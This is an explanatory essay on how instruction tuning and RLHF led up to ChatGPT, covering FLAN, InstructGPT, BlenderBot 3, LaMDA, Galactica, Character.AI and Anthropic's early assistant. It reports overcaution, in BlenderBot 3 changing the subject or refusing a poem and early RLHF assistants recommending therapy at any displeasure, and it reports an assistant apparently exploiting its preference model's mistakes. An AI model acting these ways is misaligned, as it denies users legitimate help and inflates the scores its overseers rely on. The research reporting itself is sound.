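*The Flan Collection*, a Google blog post (Longpre and Roberts, 2023), credits FLAN with introducing instruction tuning and lists InstructGPT among the work that extended it. This is rather generous to Google, because OpenAI's customers had been using an early InstructGPT for about eight months when the FLAN paper appeared, and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had already published the same basic idea in April 2021.

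Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) took the instructions for *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* from the guides that researchers usually write for the crowdworkers who produce a dataset. They collected these guides for nine datasets and split them into 61 small tasks, which they called Natural Instructions. They trained BART, a model with only 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. They scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. BART scored 32 with instructions and 13 without. Models trained separately on each test task averaged 66.

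Mishra and colleagues also reported that BART had beaten GPT-3, a model over a thousand times larger, by 32 to 24. But the instructions included examples of wrong answers, which seem to have confused GPT-3 badly. Without them, GPT-3 scored 44 and BART 35. They also said their GPT-3 had not been fine-tuned, but the engine they named, davinci-instruct, was most likely OpenAI's early instruction-following version. They limited its answers to 16 tokens.

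A year later the project had grown to 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) used 757 of them to train Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter model based on T5. Results kept improving as the number of training tasks grew, but adding examples beyond 64 per task didn't help. A smaller T5 trained on all 757 tasks did about as well as a 3-billion-parameter one trained on 128.

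Wang and colleagues made the models write out their answers, which is a harder and more realistic test than choosing from a list. These are the ROUGE-L scores on 119 unseen English tasks:

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T5, adapted for next-word prediction | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |

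T0 barely beat the model it was built from. Wang and colleagues suspected that their instructions were too different in style from those T0 was trained on, since their tasks came with definitions averaging 57 words and two worked examples each. T0 had thus learned to follow instructions similar to those in its training, which is a narrower skill than following instructions in general. A chatbot needs the general skill because people phrase their requests in many different styles.

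### OpenAI's test

FLAN and InstructGPT were built on different underlying models, so comparing them as published would not have isolated the effect of the training method. Ouyang and colleagues therefore used the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as the starting point each time. They fine-tuned one copy on FLAN's data and another on the largest version of T0's, which they cut to about a million examples to make the datasets comparable in size. They kept the checkpoint from each run that their reward model scored highest, as they did for their own supervised model.

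Labellers then compared answers to requests from OpenAI's customers. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN-trained model 78% of the time and to the T0-trained model 79% of the time, each with a margin of error of four points.

That sounds like a victory for RLHF, but the researchers also had a GPT-3 trained by supervised fine-tuning alone, like the FLAN and T0 copies, but on contractors' answers. It served as the yardstick for the others:

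| GPT-3 after training on | Amount of data | Preferred to the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| T0's tasks | About 900,000 examples | 26.8% |
| FLAN's tasks | About 900,000 examples | 29.8% |
| Contractors' answers (the yardstick) | About 13,000 prompts | – |
| Contractors' answers, then RLHF (InstructGPT) | The same, plus rankings | 73.4% |

Ouyang and colleagues describe the FLAN and T0 models as "slightly worse" than the baseline, but this understates the gap, since the models lost about seven comparisons out of ten. Training on the contractors' answers produced a much better assistant with roughly a seventieth of the data.

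RLHF accounts for only part of InstructGPT's 78% win rate against the FLAN model. The baseline model beat FLAN by about 2.4 to 1, and InstructGPT beat the baseline by about 2.8 to 1. This suggests that replacing academic tasks with the right kind of example helped nearly as much as adding RLHF. The estimate is rough, because the two ratios multiply to about 6.5 to 1, while InstructGPT's direct lead over FLAN was only about 3.5 to 1.

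### What people wanted from the models

The FLAN and T0 models were better than GPT-3 on its own, but only about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. It seems strange that a million examples of following instructions should be worth no more than a good opening paragraph. The explanation Ouyang and colleagues give is that the examples were of the wrong things. Their contractors sorted customers' requests by purpose:

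| Purpose | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Generating text, such as a story or an email | 45.6% |
| Answering questions | 15.0% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarising | 4.2% |
| Classifying | 3.5% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |
| Other | 3.5% |

Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. Academic datasets lean toward classification and question answering because researchers who test a model on thousands of items need a program to mark the answers. A program can easily mark "positive" or "Paris", but a polite email to a landlord can be written in hundreds of ways, and a dataset would normally hold only one of them. Ouyang and colleagues add that it is also hard to make academic datasets as varied as real users' requests.

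Wang and colleagues admit that their collection of 1,616 tasks is "skewed to short responses". More tasks of this kind would have made a model more adaptable but given it little practice at writing a page of text.

OpenAI ran this comparison under conditions close to those of InstructGPT's training. The test requests came from the same source as the training requests, though from different customers, and people had typed them into early versions of InstructGPT. The main judges were contractors from the team that had produced the training data. When Wang and colleagues tested the models on their own academic tasks, their small model beat InstructGPT by ten ROUGE-L points. The scoring may have helped their model. If the reference answer is "positive", the correct reply "This review is positive" gets only 40 out of 100 under the usual ROUGE-L formula, because only one of its four words matches.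 That probably isn't the main reason for the lead, though, because the models were given two worked examples showing the expected format, and crowdworkers' judgements followed the ROUGE-L scores closely.

So each side won on the kind of task it had trained for. OpenAI's test is more useful for predicting who could have built a usable chatbot, because its requests came from people who wanted something done. But those people weren't typical members of the public. OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had begun with its own employees' contacts, and many were building products. Users of a free chat page might have wanted more chat or more help with homework, and they might have found a FLAN-like model a little better or worse than OpenAI's customers did.

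### Could others have found better examples?

OpenAI had the advantage of seeing what its customers typed, but they rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions, so Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to write some. The contractors invented tasks of all sorts, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and turned the uses that people had mentioned in their waitlist applications into requests. OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT models on this material. Customers then tried those models, and most later training requests came from what they typed.

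Google or Meta could have copied the first step without customers by hiring contractors to think of things an assistant might do, but the later step needs users. Google published the code for FLAN's training data but didn't offer the model to the public, so it had no comparable stream of requests to learn from.

Google also did not change direction quickly after OpenAI published its results in March 2022. That October it released two new instruction-tuned families, Flan-PaLM, based on its much larger PaLM model, and Flan-T5, which anyone could download. Flan-T5 improved on the earlier public models. Longpre reports in *The FLAN Collection* that it outperformed previous work by 3 to 17% across various tests, and that mixing requests with and without worked examples during training made the model better at both. But Tay, one of the Google researchers involved, acknowledges in *A New Open Source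 Flan 20B with UL2* that the Flan models had been trained primarily on academic tasks. That post, which announced a later model in the series, highlights scores on Big-Bench Hard and MMLU, which are standard academic benchmarks.

A month before ChatGPT, Google had large models that followed instructions, but it was still training them mainly on academic exercises. Ouyang and colleagues thought that the most broadly capable instruction-following model would be trained on both those exercises and the kinds of requests customers make. A company could have built one without RLHF by adding several thousand contractor-written answers to the Flan data.

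## What happened to the chatbots that the public could use before ChatGPT?

Most of these chatbots made little impression. Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public web page in August 2022, but few people paid it much attention after a weekend of bad press. Google let some people talk to LaMDA, but mainly about dogs. Meta withdrew Galactica, which wrote about science, after three days. The exception was Character.AI, a start-up founded by two researchers who had worked on LaMDA, which opened to the public in September 2022 and became popular.

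### How BlenderBot 3 wrote a reply

Meta's first BlenderBot (2020) had 9 billion parameters and could mix small talk with sympathy and some general knowledge. BlenderBot 2 added web search and a long-term memory. BlenderBot 3 (2022) kept both, and its largest version had 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3. Meta built that version on OPT-175B, a base model it had shared with researchers earlier that year.

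Shuster and colleagues split the work of replying into small steps. One model carried out all of them except the web search itself, with a code in its input marking the current step. Suppose a user writes, "My boiler's broken again. How long are these things meant to last?" (The boiler example is invented.)

1. The model decides whether to search the web and whether to consult its memory. For the search, it outputs either "do search" or "do not search".
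2. It writes a query, perhaps "average boiler lifespan", and a search engine called Mojeek returns some documents.
3. It picks out a useful passage. In the training examples for this step, the passage was always copied word for word from a document, to discourage the model from making up facts.
4. It picks a stored memory, such as "I live in a rented flat."
5. It writes the reply, with the conversation, the passage and the memory all in its input.

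The model also summarises the user's latest message as a new memory if it contains anything worth keeping. In the paper's example, "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!" becomes "I have a black cat." If a reply needs neither search nor memory, the model picks a topic from the conversation, such as "boiler", and bases the reply on it.

Meta fine-tuned the model on about 20 public datasets. Some contained factual questions, which taught the model when and how to search. Others contained conversations in which crowdworkers played invented characters, booked restaurants or talked about their feelings. One came from a text adventure game set in a medieval fantasy world.

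The requests in the newest dataset were the closest to what people now ask of an assistant. Crowdworkers asked earlier chatbots for help with about 1,000 kinds of task, such as finding healthy recipes. When a reply was poor, they marked which step had gone wrong and wrote a better search query or a better answer. Human feedback shaped BlenderBot 3 through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate these corrections. According to the paper, the released version didn't yet use Director, although Meta's launch post gives the impression that it did. Director is a method in which a classifier trained on good and bad replies influences each word as the model writes.

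A separate classifier and a list of keywords screened users' messages to BlenderBot 3 and its draft replies. If either flagged something, the chatbot changed the subject. It had prepared answers for self-harm and medical topics such as Covid. Meta had also trained it to respond gracefully when someone objected to a remark.

If a bad reply got through, the user could click a thumbs-down button and choose a reason. BlenderBot 3 then apologised and sometimes asked what it should have said. Meta planned to train later versions on this feedback, which is risky if some users are trolls. In a test where half the users were trolls, ordinary training produced an error rate of 31%. Filtering out suspicious messages, taking each user's whole record into account, cut the rate to 12%.

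### Was it better than the earlier BlenderBots?

Crowdworkers had short conversations with the models on a wide range of subjects and, in a separate setting, asked them for help with tasks that required a web search.

| | BlenderBot | BlenderBot 2 | BlenderBot 3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short conversations** | | | |
| Engaging replies | 93.9% | 92.5% | 88.1% |
| Knowledgeable replies | 14.7% | 22.9% | 46.4% |
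| Factually incorrect replies | 5.1% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Overall rating out of 5 | 4.32 | 4.11 | 4.45 |
| **Tasks** | | | |
| Good replies | 24.8% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| Overall rating out of 5 | 2.63 | 3.09 | 4.08 |

BlenderBot 3 was much better at tasks, but hardly better at small talk than the 2020 model, which relied on friendly remarks and seldom mentioned facts. Fine-tuning accounts for a good part of the gain on tasks, since OPT-175B with worked examples in its prompt gave good replies only 43% of the time. About one in three of BlenderBot 3's replies still wasn't good.

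Meta claimed in its launch post that BlenderBot 3 was factually incorrect 47% less often than BlenderBot 2, but the paper's figures show a reduction of about a third. Meta probably calculated the difference as a percentage of BlenderBot 3's errors instead of BlenderBot 2's, since BlenderBot 2 made about 47% more errors than BlenderBot 3.

Shuster and colleagues also compared BlenderBot 3 with text-davinci-002, the supervised model that OpenAI was selling at the time, on questions about recent news. Judges found BlenderBot 3 more up to date in 82% of the comparisons and more specific in 76%, as expected, since only BlenderBot 3 could search the web. They rated the two about equally truthful and interesting, but thought OpenAI's model made more sense, by 57% to 43%. This is a respectable result for Meta, but search helped most with current events, and the paper has no similar comparison on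 tasks such as writing a letter or fixing a program.

### The public demo

The demo opened on 5 August 2022. It was free but open only to adults in the United States, who had to accept that the chatbot was for research and entertainment and agree not to provoke it into offensive remarks.

Three days after Meta launched BlenderBot 3, Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* that it had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. According to Fortune (2022), Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, called some of the replies painful to see but defended the demo. She argued that researchers couldn't build robust chatbots without such public tests.

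Pineau also reported that users had flagged only 0.11% of replies as inappropriate in the first few days. Meta's researchers later paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the conversations. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) gives the results for the period up to 17 November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared.

| Share of BlenderBot 3's replies | Flagged by users | Judged so by crowdworkers |
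|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| Nonsensical | 1.04% | 6.0% |
| Off topic, or ignoring the user | 0.85% | 8.5% |

The crowdworkers found about eleven times as many inappropriate replies as the users had flagged. Most users never rated anything, and fewer than 5% of replies got a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The published flag rates accurately reflected what users clicked, but they made the chatbot look better than it was.

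The crowdworkers judged 17% of BlenderBot 3's replies bad, usually because they made no sense or ignored the last message. The average conversation had about twelve replies from the chatbot, so a typical user would have seen about two bad ones. Offensive replies were much rarer, at 1.1%, but that is still roughly 30,000 of the 2.8 million replies.

The users behaved worse than the chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 10.3% of the users' messages inappropriate, and the researchers classed about a quarter of the conversations as adversarial because they contained enough flagged messages.

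Interest in Meta's chatbot seems to have faded quickly. Meta counted 70,000 conversations by 8 August and about 228,000 by 17 November. If the two counts are comparable, nearly a third of the conversations took place in the first few days. The later count includes only people who agreed to share their data, so the true share may be lower. Both counts are far below ChatGPT's use in its first week.

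### Why people didn't like it much

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that BlenderBot 3 was boring "because it was made safe". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), he gave the example that BlenderBot 3 changed the subject if a user mentioned religion, whereas ChatGPT would write a prayer for a rabbi to read to Congress.

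LeCun was probably partly right. A chatbot that changes the subject whenever a keyword comes up will seem to be ignoring people, and this was one of the crowdworkers' main complaints. Meta's launch post had warned of exactly this. The checks weren't even very accurate. On conversations from the demo, the original safety classifier scored 51 out of 100, compared with 80 to 94 on the standard tests. (That comparison is a little unfair, because any unsafe reply that reached a user was by definition one the classifier had missed.)

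A later experiment suggests that the dullness came more from crude safety measures than from safety itself. Xu and colleagues trained a small version of BlenderBot 3 to answer provocation with one stock sentence about changing the subject. It then used the sentence in innocent conversations too, and the share of its replies that a reward model approved of fell from about 90% to 40%. When they varied the sentence and added examples of when not to use it, approval returned to 90%. Under the most hostile conditions they tested, the updated safety classifier still rated more than 99% of the replies safe, compared with 60% before any of this training.

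Xu and colleagues partly blame the publicity. Before the launch, a small advertising campaign had brought Meta a few users, who mostly had ordinary conversations. After the press coverage, many people came to argue about politics or ask about Facebook and its chief executive. This helps explain the hostility, but not why a friendly user would have got two bad replies in an average conversation.

The researchers' other explanation is that people didn't know what BlenderBot 3 was for. Meta meant it to play a human character, but the ordinary chat window didn't make this clear. Some of the training data came from a fantasy game in which each player had a role and scored points for playing it well. Most people in the game behaved well and seldom talked about whether the model was a bot.

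In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 people after each had chatted with a research chatbot for 10 to 20 minutes. They argue that a research chatbot gives its users no reason for the conversation, no idea whom they are talking to and no sense of what it can do. The half of participants who saw a simple cartoon face on the page rated the chatbot higher on nearly every question, although most participants said the face hadn't affected them.

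The typical participant gave BlenderBot 3 the top mark for friendliness, the lowest mark for offensiveness and 4 out of 5 for accuracy. Asked whether they would want to talk to it again, participants averaged about 3 out of 5. They seem to have found it pleasant but had no particular use for it. Because they were paid volunteers trying to be helpful, the public was presumably less enthusiastic.

Meta eventually improved the conversations. For BlenderBot 3x, published in June 2023, Xu and colleagues used a reward model to sort replies from the demo into good and bad. They then trained the chatbot to imitate the good ones and avoid the bad ones, without the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used. On a sample of harmless conversations, the share of good replies rose from 85.3% to 94.4% with the same base model, which means the share of bad replies fell by more than half. There's no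 sign that this training also made BlenderBot a better assistant.

### LaMDA in a test kitchen

Google announced an app called AI Test Kitchen in May 2022 and began letting people in that August. According to Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot*, it started with small groups of Android users in the United States. Other countries followed, and each user had to join a waiting list. Google (2022) said the purpose was to learn from outside feedback. Users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue.

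The app ran LaMDA, after further work on safety, but it offered only three demos:

- **Imagine It** described a place that the user named and suggested where to go next.
- **List It** broke a goal down into smaller tasks.
- **Talk About It (Dogs Edition)** allowed open conversation, provided that it was about dogs.

A Gizmodo Australia reporter tried all three demos. The reporter most enjoyed the dog demo, in which LaMDA played a tennis ball, and found the conversation natural and lively, though it ended after five or six messages. List It was duller but gave fairly accurate instructions for deleting a Twitter account, which suggests that LaMDA could have helped the public with everyday tasks if Google had let people ask for more.

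Google restricted access to LaMDA because its own testers had found that the model could still stereotype people, and that it sometimes couldn't distinguish harmless messages from attempts to provoke it, so it didn't answer them. By January 2023 the company still hadn't opened LaMDA to the general public.

AI Test Kitchen is very weak evidence of whether people would have liked LaMDA, because nobody could have used the app to write something like an email to a landlord, however good the model was.

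### Galactica's three days

Meta released a demo of Galactica in mid-November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT. Meta presented the language model, trained on millions of scientific papers and similar texts, as a tool for scientists that could summarise research or draft an article. It hadn't gone through RLHF. Scientists soon showed that it could produce authoritative-looking nonsense, and the demo went offline after three days. According to The Decoder, LeCun later said that Galactica's own team had taken it down, not Meta's management or public relations staff.

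Meta had left BlenderBot 3 online after it made racist comments, three months before withdrawing Galactica. One reason for the difference was probably what Meta had promised. People were more forgiving of nonsense from a chatbot labelled as entertainment than of made-up science from a scientific assistant. ChatGPT also made up facts, and Fortune (2023) contrasted its reception with the bad press for both of Meta's models. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a tool for general conversation, where a false statement is easier to overlook than in a scientific paper.

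### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google and founded Character.AI, which opened its public beta in September 2022. Anyone could create a chatbot by writing a short description of a real person or an imaginary figure, then talk to it or share it with others. The service was mainly for entertainment, but users could also create practical chatbots, such as a patient writing tutor.

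The company didn't publish a paper on how it trained its first model. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Shazeer said in January 2023 that user feedback had been invaluable, and that engagement rose by more than 30% the first time he applied it. He may have used the feedback for reranking, more supervised fine-tuning or some form of RLHF. Given the date of his statement, the improvement may have come after ChatGPT's release. His purpose was clearly commercial. A company that makes its money from a chatbot has good reason to train it on what users like, whether or not anyone there worries about AI safety.

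Character.AI kept its chatbots online and found a large audience, mostly in 2023. By then ChatGPT had made chatbots familiar to the public, so this growth is weaker evidence of what Character.AI could do without ChatGPT's influence than its earlier launch is. In August 2024 Google rehired both founders and licensed the company's technology.

### Why ChatGPT, and not one of these?

| System | Who could use it | Main purpose | Human judgements in training | Result |
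|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | Adults in the US | Conversation, research | Corrections, used for SFT | Stayed online, few users |
| AI Test Kitchen | People on a waiting list | Feedback on LaMDA | Ratings and corrections, without RLHF | Mild approval |
| Galactica | The public | Scientific writing | No RLHF | Gone in three days |
| Character.AI | The public | Invented characters | User feedback, method unpublished | Popular |
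| ChatGPT | The public | General help | SFT and RLHF | A million users in five days |

ChatGPT was free and had a chat page, which helps explain why it attracted so much more attention than OpenAI's earlier models, which the company had sold to developers. These two things don't explain why it attracted more attention than the other public chatbots, because all five were free and BlenderBot 3 had a chat page that worked much like ChatGPT's.

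Galactica's fate depended on how much criticism its owner would tolerate, and AI Test Kitchen was restricted out of caution. But anyone in the US could still use BlenderBot 3 when ChatGPT appeared, so neither reason explains why it didn't become as popular. Its offensive replies don't explain this either, since Xu and colleagues point out that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot also produced inappropriate replies, and people still flocked to them.

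The remaining question is the quality of BlenderBot 3's answers, and the cases are much less help with it. BlenderBot 3 had a different base model from ChatGPT, different training examples and no RLHF, and it was much quicker to change the subject. One person who tried both in early 2023 reported that BlenderBot 3 refused to write a poem and gave a strange answer about sorting a list in Python, while ChatGPT did both well. Any of the four differences between the systems could have caused the difference in their answers.

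Some evidence suggests that a better base model wouldn't have been enough. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, a newer Meta model, on the data they had used for BlenderBot 3. The 65-billion-parameter version gave good replies 75.8% of the time, well below BlenderBot 3's 85.3%. This isn't conclusive, because Llama was smaller and its original training data contained less conversation. The test also measured chatting, and a strong base model may matter more for tasks like writing a program.

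The training examples seem to be the most likely cause of BlenderBot 3's weaknesses. Meta's datasets were full of people making conversation, and a model that imitates them will respond to a request for an email with small talk instead of writing it. OpenAI's contractors wrote examples that carried out such requests. This explanation fits OpenAI's finding that training on the wrong kind of example produced a much worse assistant, but BlenderBot 3 alone isn't enough to confirm it.

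Character.AI was also built for chat, and people liked it, so a chatbot doesn't have to do useful work to be popular. Unlike BlenderBot 3, it gave users a reason for the conversation. They knew whom they were talking to because they had chosen or invented the character, which is close to what Behrooz and colleagues found missing. But Character.AI also had its own model and a less cautious owner, and nobody has tested BlenderBot 3 behind Character.AI's interface or Character.AI's model behind BlenderBot 3's.

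Character.AI is the most important case in this group for the world in which OpenAI never releases ChatGPT (A). Two people who knew how to build LaMDA had already left Google, which was holding it back, and had released a free public chatbot ten weeks before ChatGPT. They were collecting user feedback and had a business reason to keep improving the chatbot. Someone would probably have noticed before long that people also wanted help with tasks such as homework.

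Character.AI is weaker evidence about a world without RLHF (C), because nobody outside the company knows what went into the model, and Shazeer could read OpenAI's published papers. It also wasn't quite a usable chatbot, because it was built mainly for entertainment. But it shows that a company other than OpenAI could open a chatbot to the public in 2022, keep it online and attract users who wanted to return.

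## What did Anthropic and DeepMind build with human feedback?

By September 2022, Anthropic had a general assistant that could draft an email on request, and DeepMind had a chatbot that answered factual questions and showed its sources. Each started as a base model with a long prompt and was later trained with RLHF. Neither company had released its model to the public when ChatGPT appeared.

### An assistant made from a prompt

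Anthropic wanted an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined these aims in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. A helpful assistant does what the user asks, and asks questions if the request is unclear. An honest one gives accurate information, and is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. A harmless one avoids insults and politely refuses to help with things like building a bomb. The aims sometimes conflicted, as the researchers had expected.

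For the first version, two researchers wrote 14 conversations between a person and a polite, accurate assistant, totaling about 4,600 words. They put these in front of the user's message as a prompt, so that the most likely continuation was another reply in the same style. They hadn't designed the prompt carefully and wrote it before they had any tests to tune it on. The largest model they used had 52 billion parameters, less than a third as many as GPT-3.

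None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. The models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, presumably because polite, careful people in web text and books rarely explain how to make bombs.

Contractors compared models by chatting with two at once and choosing the more helpful and honest reply at each turn, which produced about 6,000 comparisons. Ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed at 52 billion. Askell and colleagues didn't believe the two largest models were equally capable and blamed the judging, since the contractors had only simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly. The tests left out unprompted models because they would seldom have kept to the format of a conversation, so the results don't show how much the prompt improved on a base model.

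The researchers doubted that prompting could achieve much more. A prompted model can imitate an honest assistant without being honest about itself. It might imply that it can book a flight, for example, much as the LaMDA chat window in Wordcraft offered to email people their drafts.

### Building the prompt in

The prompt took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens that these models could take in at once, and they had to process it in every conversation. Fine-tuning a model on the 14 conversations would remove the need for the prompt, but the model can learn the wrong thing from them. Askell and colleagues give the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. If the list is in a model's prompt, the model predicts that 64 comes next. Fine-tuning on the list instead teaches the model what such lists look like, without leading it to predict that a new text will begin with 64.

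They therefore invented context distillation, which has two steps:

1. Put the prompt in front of some text, and record the probabilities that the original model gives to each possible next token.
2. Remove the prompt, and train a copy of the model to give the same probabilities for the same text.

Training minimises this quantity:

$$L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

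$C$ is the prompt and $X$ is the text that follows it. $p_0$ is the original model, which stays fixed, and $p_\theta$ is the copy in training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they match. Suppose that, after a request for an email to a landlord, the original model gives "Dear" a probability of 60% with the prompt and 2% without it. Distillation pushes the copy's probability for "Dear" without the prompt towards 60%.

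*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the training recipe. Half of the text came from the original training data. The other half came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, with each question formatted as the user's message and a top-rated answer as the assistant's reply. At each point, the researchers stored only the 50 most likely next tokens and grouped the rest together. This training used 350 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the 400 billion in the original training.

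Contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, so distillation slightly reduced quality but freed the space the prompt had taken up. Anthropic used the distilled model as the starting point for RLHF but dropped distillation within a year. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) explain in *Constitutional AI* that it brought little benefit because RLHF improved the models so much more.

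By December 2021 Anthropic had made a rudimentary assistant from a base model and 14 written conversations, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Any organisation with a good base model could have done the same.

### Why ask people to compare replies?

Before Anthropic trained an assistant with RLHF, Askell and colleagues tested when a model learns more from comparisons of answers than from examples of good ones. They trained some models to imitate good answers and others, called preference models, to score better answers above worse ones. Then they measured how accurately each kind picked the better answer.

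In three of the nine datasets, answers vary in quality by degrees, as with summaries of a Reddit post. Preference modelling did much better than the other method on these, and its lead tended to grow with model size. In the other six, an answer is either right or wrong, as when a program passes or fails its tests, and the two methods did about equally well. An email to a landlord is more like a summary, because it can be adequate, good or excellent. However, these experiments measured how well models recognise good answers, not how well they write them.

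Anthropic also trained its preference models first on millions of human judgements already available on websites, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit, and reversals of vandalism by Wikipedia's editors. Large preference models trained this way then needed fewer comparisons from paid workers.

### Collecting the comparisons

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's models and choose between two replies to each message. In one task, the workers asked for help with anything that involved text, such as editing a document or talking through a decision, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and chose the more harmful reply.

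| Model the crowdworkers talked to | Comparisons for helpfulness | Comparisons for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same with reranking, usually of 16 drafts | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models | 22,000 | None |

Anthropic's researchers largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When the team checked, about 20 workers were supplying some 80% of the data, so a few people had a lot of influence. The researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They had told the crowdworkers not to reward lies, but the crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

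A preference model learned to predict the choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the assistant to score well on it. The assistant was trained on about 137,000 prompts from the crowdworkers' conversations and 369,000 generated by a language model. Anthropic also penalized the assistant for drifting from the starting model, but set the penalty so low that the researchers suspected it was unnecessary. The penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points. A 0.1-point difference changes the predicted chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 52.5%.

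OpenAI's contractors had written thousands of example answers for InstructGPT before RLHF began. Anthropic skipped this step and used the 14 conversations instead.

For the last part of the project, Anthropic retrained the preference model and the assistant about once a week for five weeks, and had crowdworkers talk to the newest assistants. It did this because a preference model trained on mediocre replies is poor at distinguishing good replies from excellent ones. Better assistants produce better replies for people to compare, which makes the next preference model better at telling them apart.

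### How much did RLHF improve the assistant?

Bai and colleagues converted the crowdworkers' choices into Elo ratings, as in chess. If one model's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, the predicted chance that a crowdworker will prefer its reply is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. One point of the preference model's score is worth about 174 Elo points.

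The crowdworkers preferred the RLHF models to the context-distilled model that RLHF training started from, and RLHF made far more difference than increasing model size. They also preferred the assistant with weekly retraining to an earlier RLHF model, but the newer assistant had about 20% more data and better training settings. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained two more models for helpfulness on equal amounts of data with identical settings. One learned only from conversations with the context-distilled model, and the other learned from an even mixture of the data in all three rows of the table above. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

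The preference model overestimated these gains, partly because real conversations differed from the prompts used in training. The assistant may also have learned to exploit the preference model's mistakes. To study this, the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They used one to train an assistant and the other to evaluate it. The two models gave similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, but after that the one used for training gave scores that were too high.

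Reranking could achieve much the same improvement as RLHF, but it took more computation per reply. In an earlier experiment, the context-distilled model wrote up to 64 drafts, and the crowdworker saw the one that the preference model scored highest. More drafts gave better results. The researchers estimated very roughly that the final RLHF models, which wrote only one draft, were about as good as the 64-draft version or better.

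Anthropic also compared its assistant with professional writers, whom it hired to write near-ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. The researchers removed the final reply from each conversation, had the RLHF model generate 17 replacements, and used the one that the preference model ranked in the middle. Crowdworkers preferred it to the writer's reply about 57% of the time. The figure was 51% for a version trained only to be helpful.

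Bai and colleagues urge caution about this result. Many of the prompts were "softball questions", and the researchers thought they could easily have written harder ones on which people would win. The writers also weren't experts on the topics, and one began an explanation of fracking by admitting they didn't know exactly how it works. The judges were Anthropic's own crowdworkers, whose tastes the model had been trained to satisfy. It is still impressive that crowdworkers liked the model's replies at least as much as a professional writer's, months before ChatGPT.

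### Small models got worse at tests

Bai and colleagues used seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and language to check whether RLHF made the models less capable. When the prompt contained no worked examples, RLHF raised the average scores of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters but lowered those of smaller models, with the change coming at around 10 billion parameters. With worked examples, the large models did about as well as before RLHF. The 14-conversation prompt had a similar effect on programming tests, lowering the small models' scores but raising those of the two largest.

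RLHF also made large models that Anthropic had already trained on Python code better at programming, even though the crowdworkers' conversations contained hardly any code. But the gain was modest, and prompting the original coding model with a few example conversations worked slightly better.

From such tests, academic researchers with a one-billion-parameter model might reasonably have concluded that RLHF damages a model, even though crowdworkers preferred the RLHF versions of even much smaller models.

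### Helpful or harmless?

Preference models trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the better reply by the other standard. If someone asks how to rob a bank, for example, the helpfulness model scores a clear, detailed plan higher, while the harmlessness model scores "I can't answer that" higher.

Training on both kinds of comparison worked much better, particularly for large models, which seem better at distinguishing reasonable requests from dangerous ones. When the researchers made the harm comparisons count ten times as much, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest preference model but only 1.5% for the largest.

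Some early RLHF assistants were overly cautious and recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the data. A model can score well on harmlessness just by refusing, while being helpful takes more skill. Crowdworkers had also picked the more harmful reply at every turn, so those conversations got steadily worse. As a result, the data had almost no examples of a good response to someone with bad intentions, such as explaining why the request is harmful and trying to talk the person out of it. The researchers called this skill "hostage negotiation". They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during RLHF.

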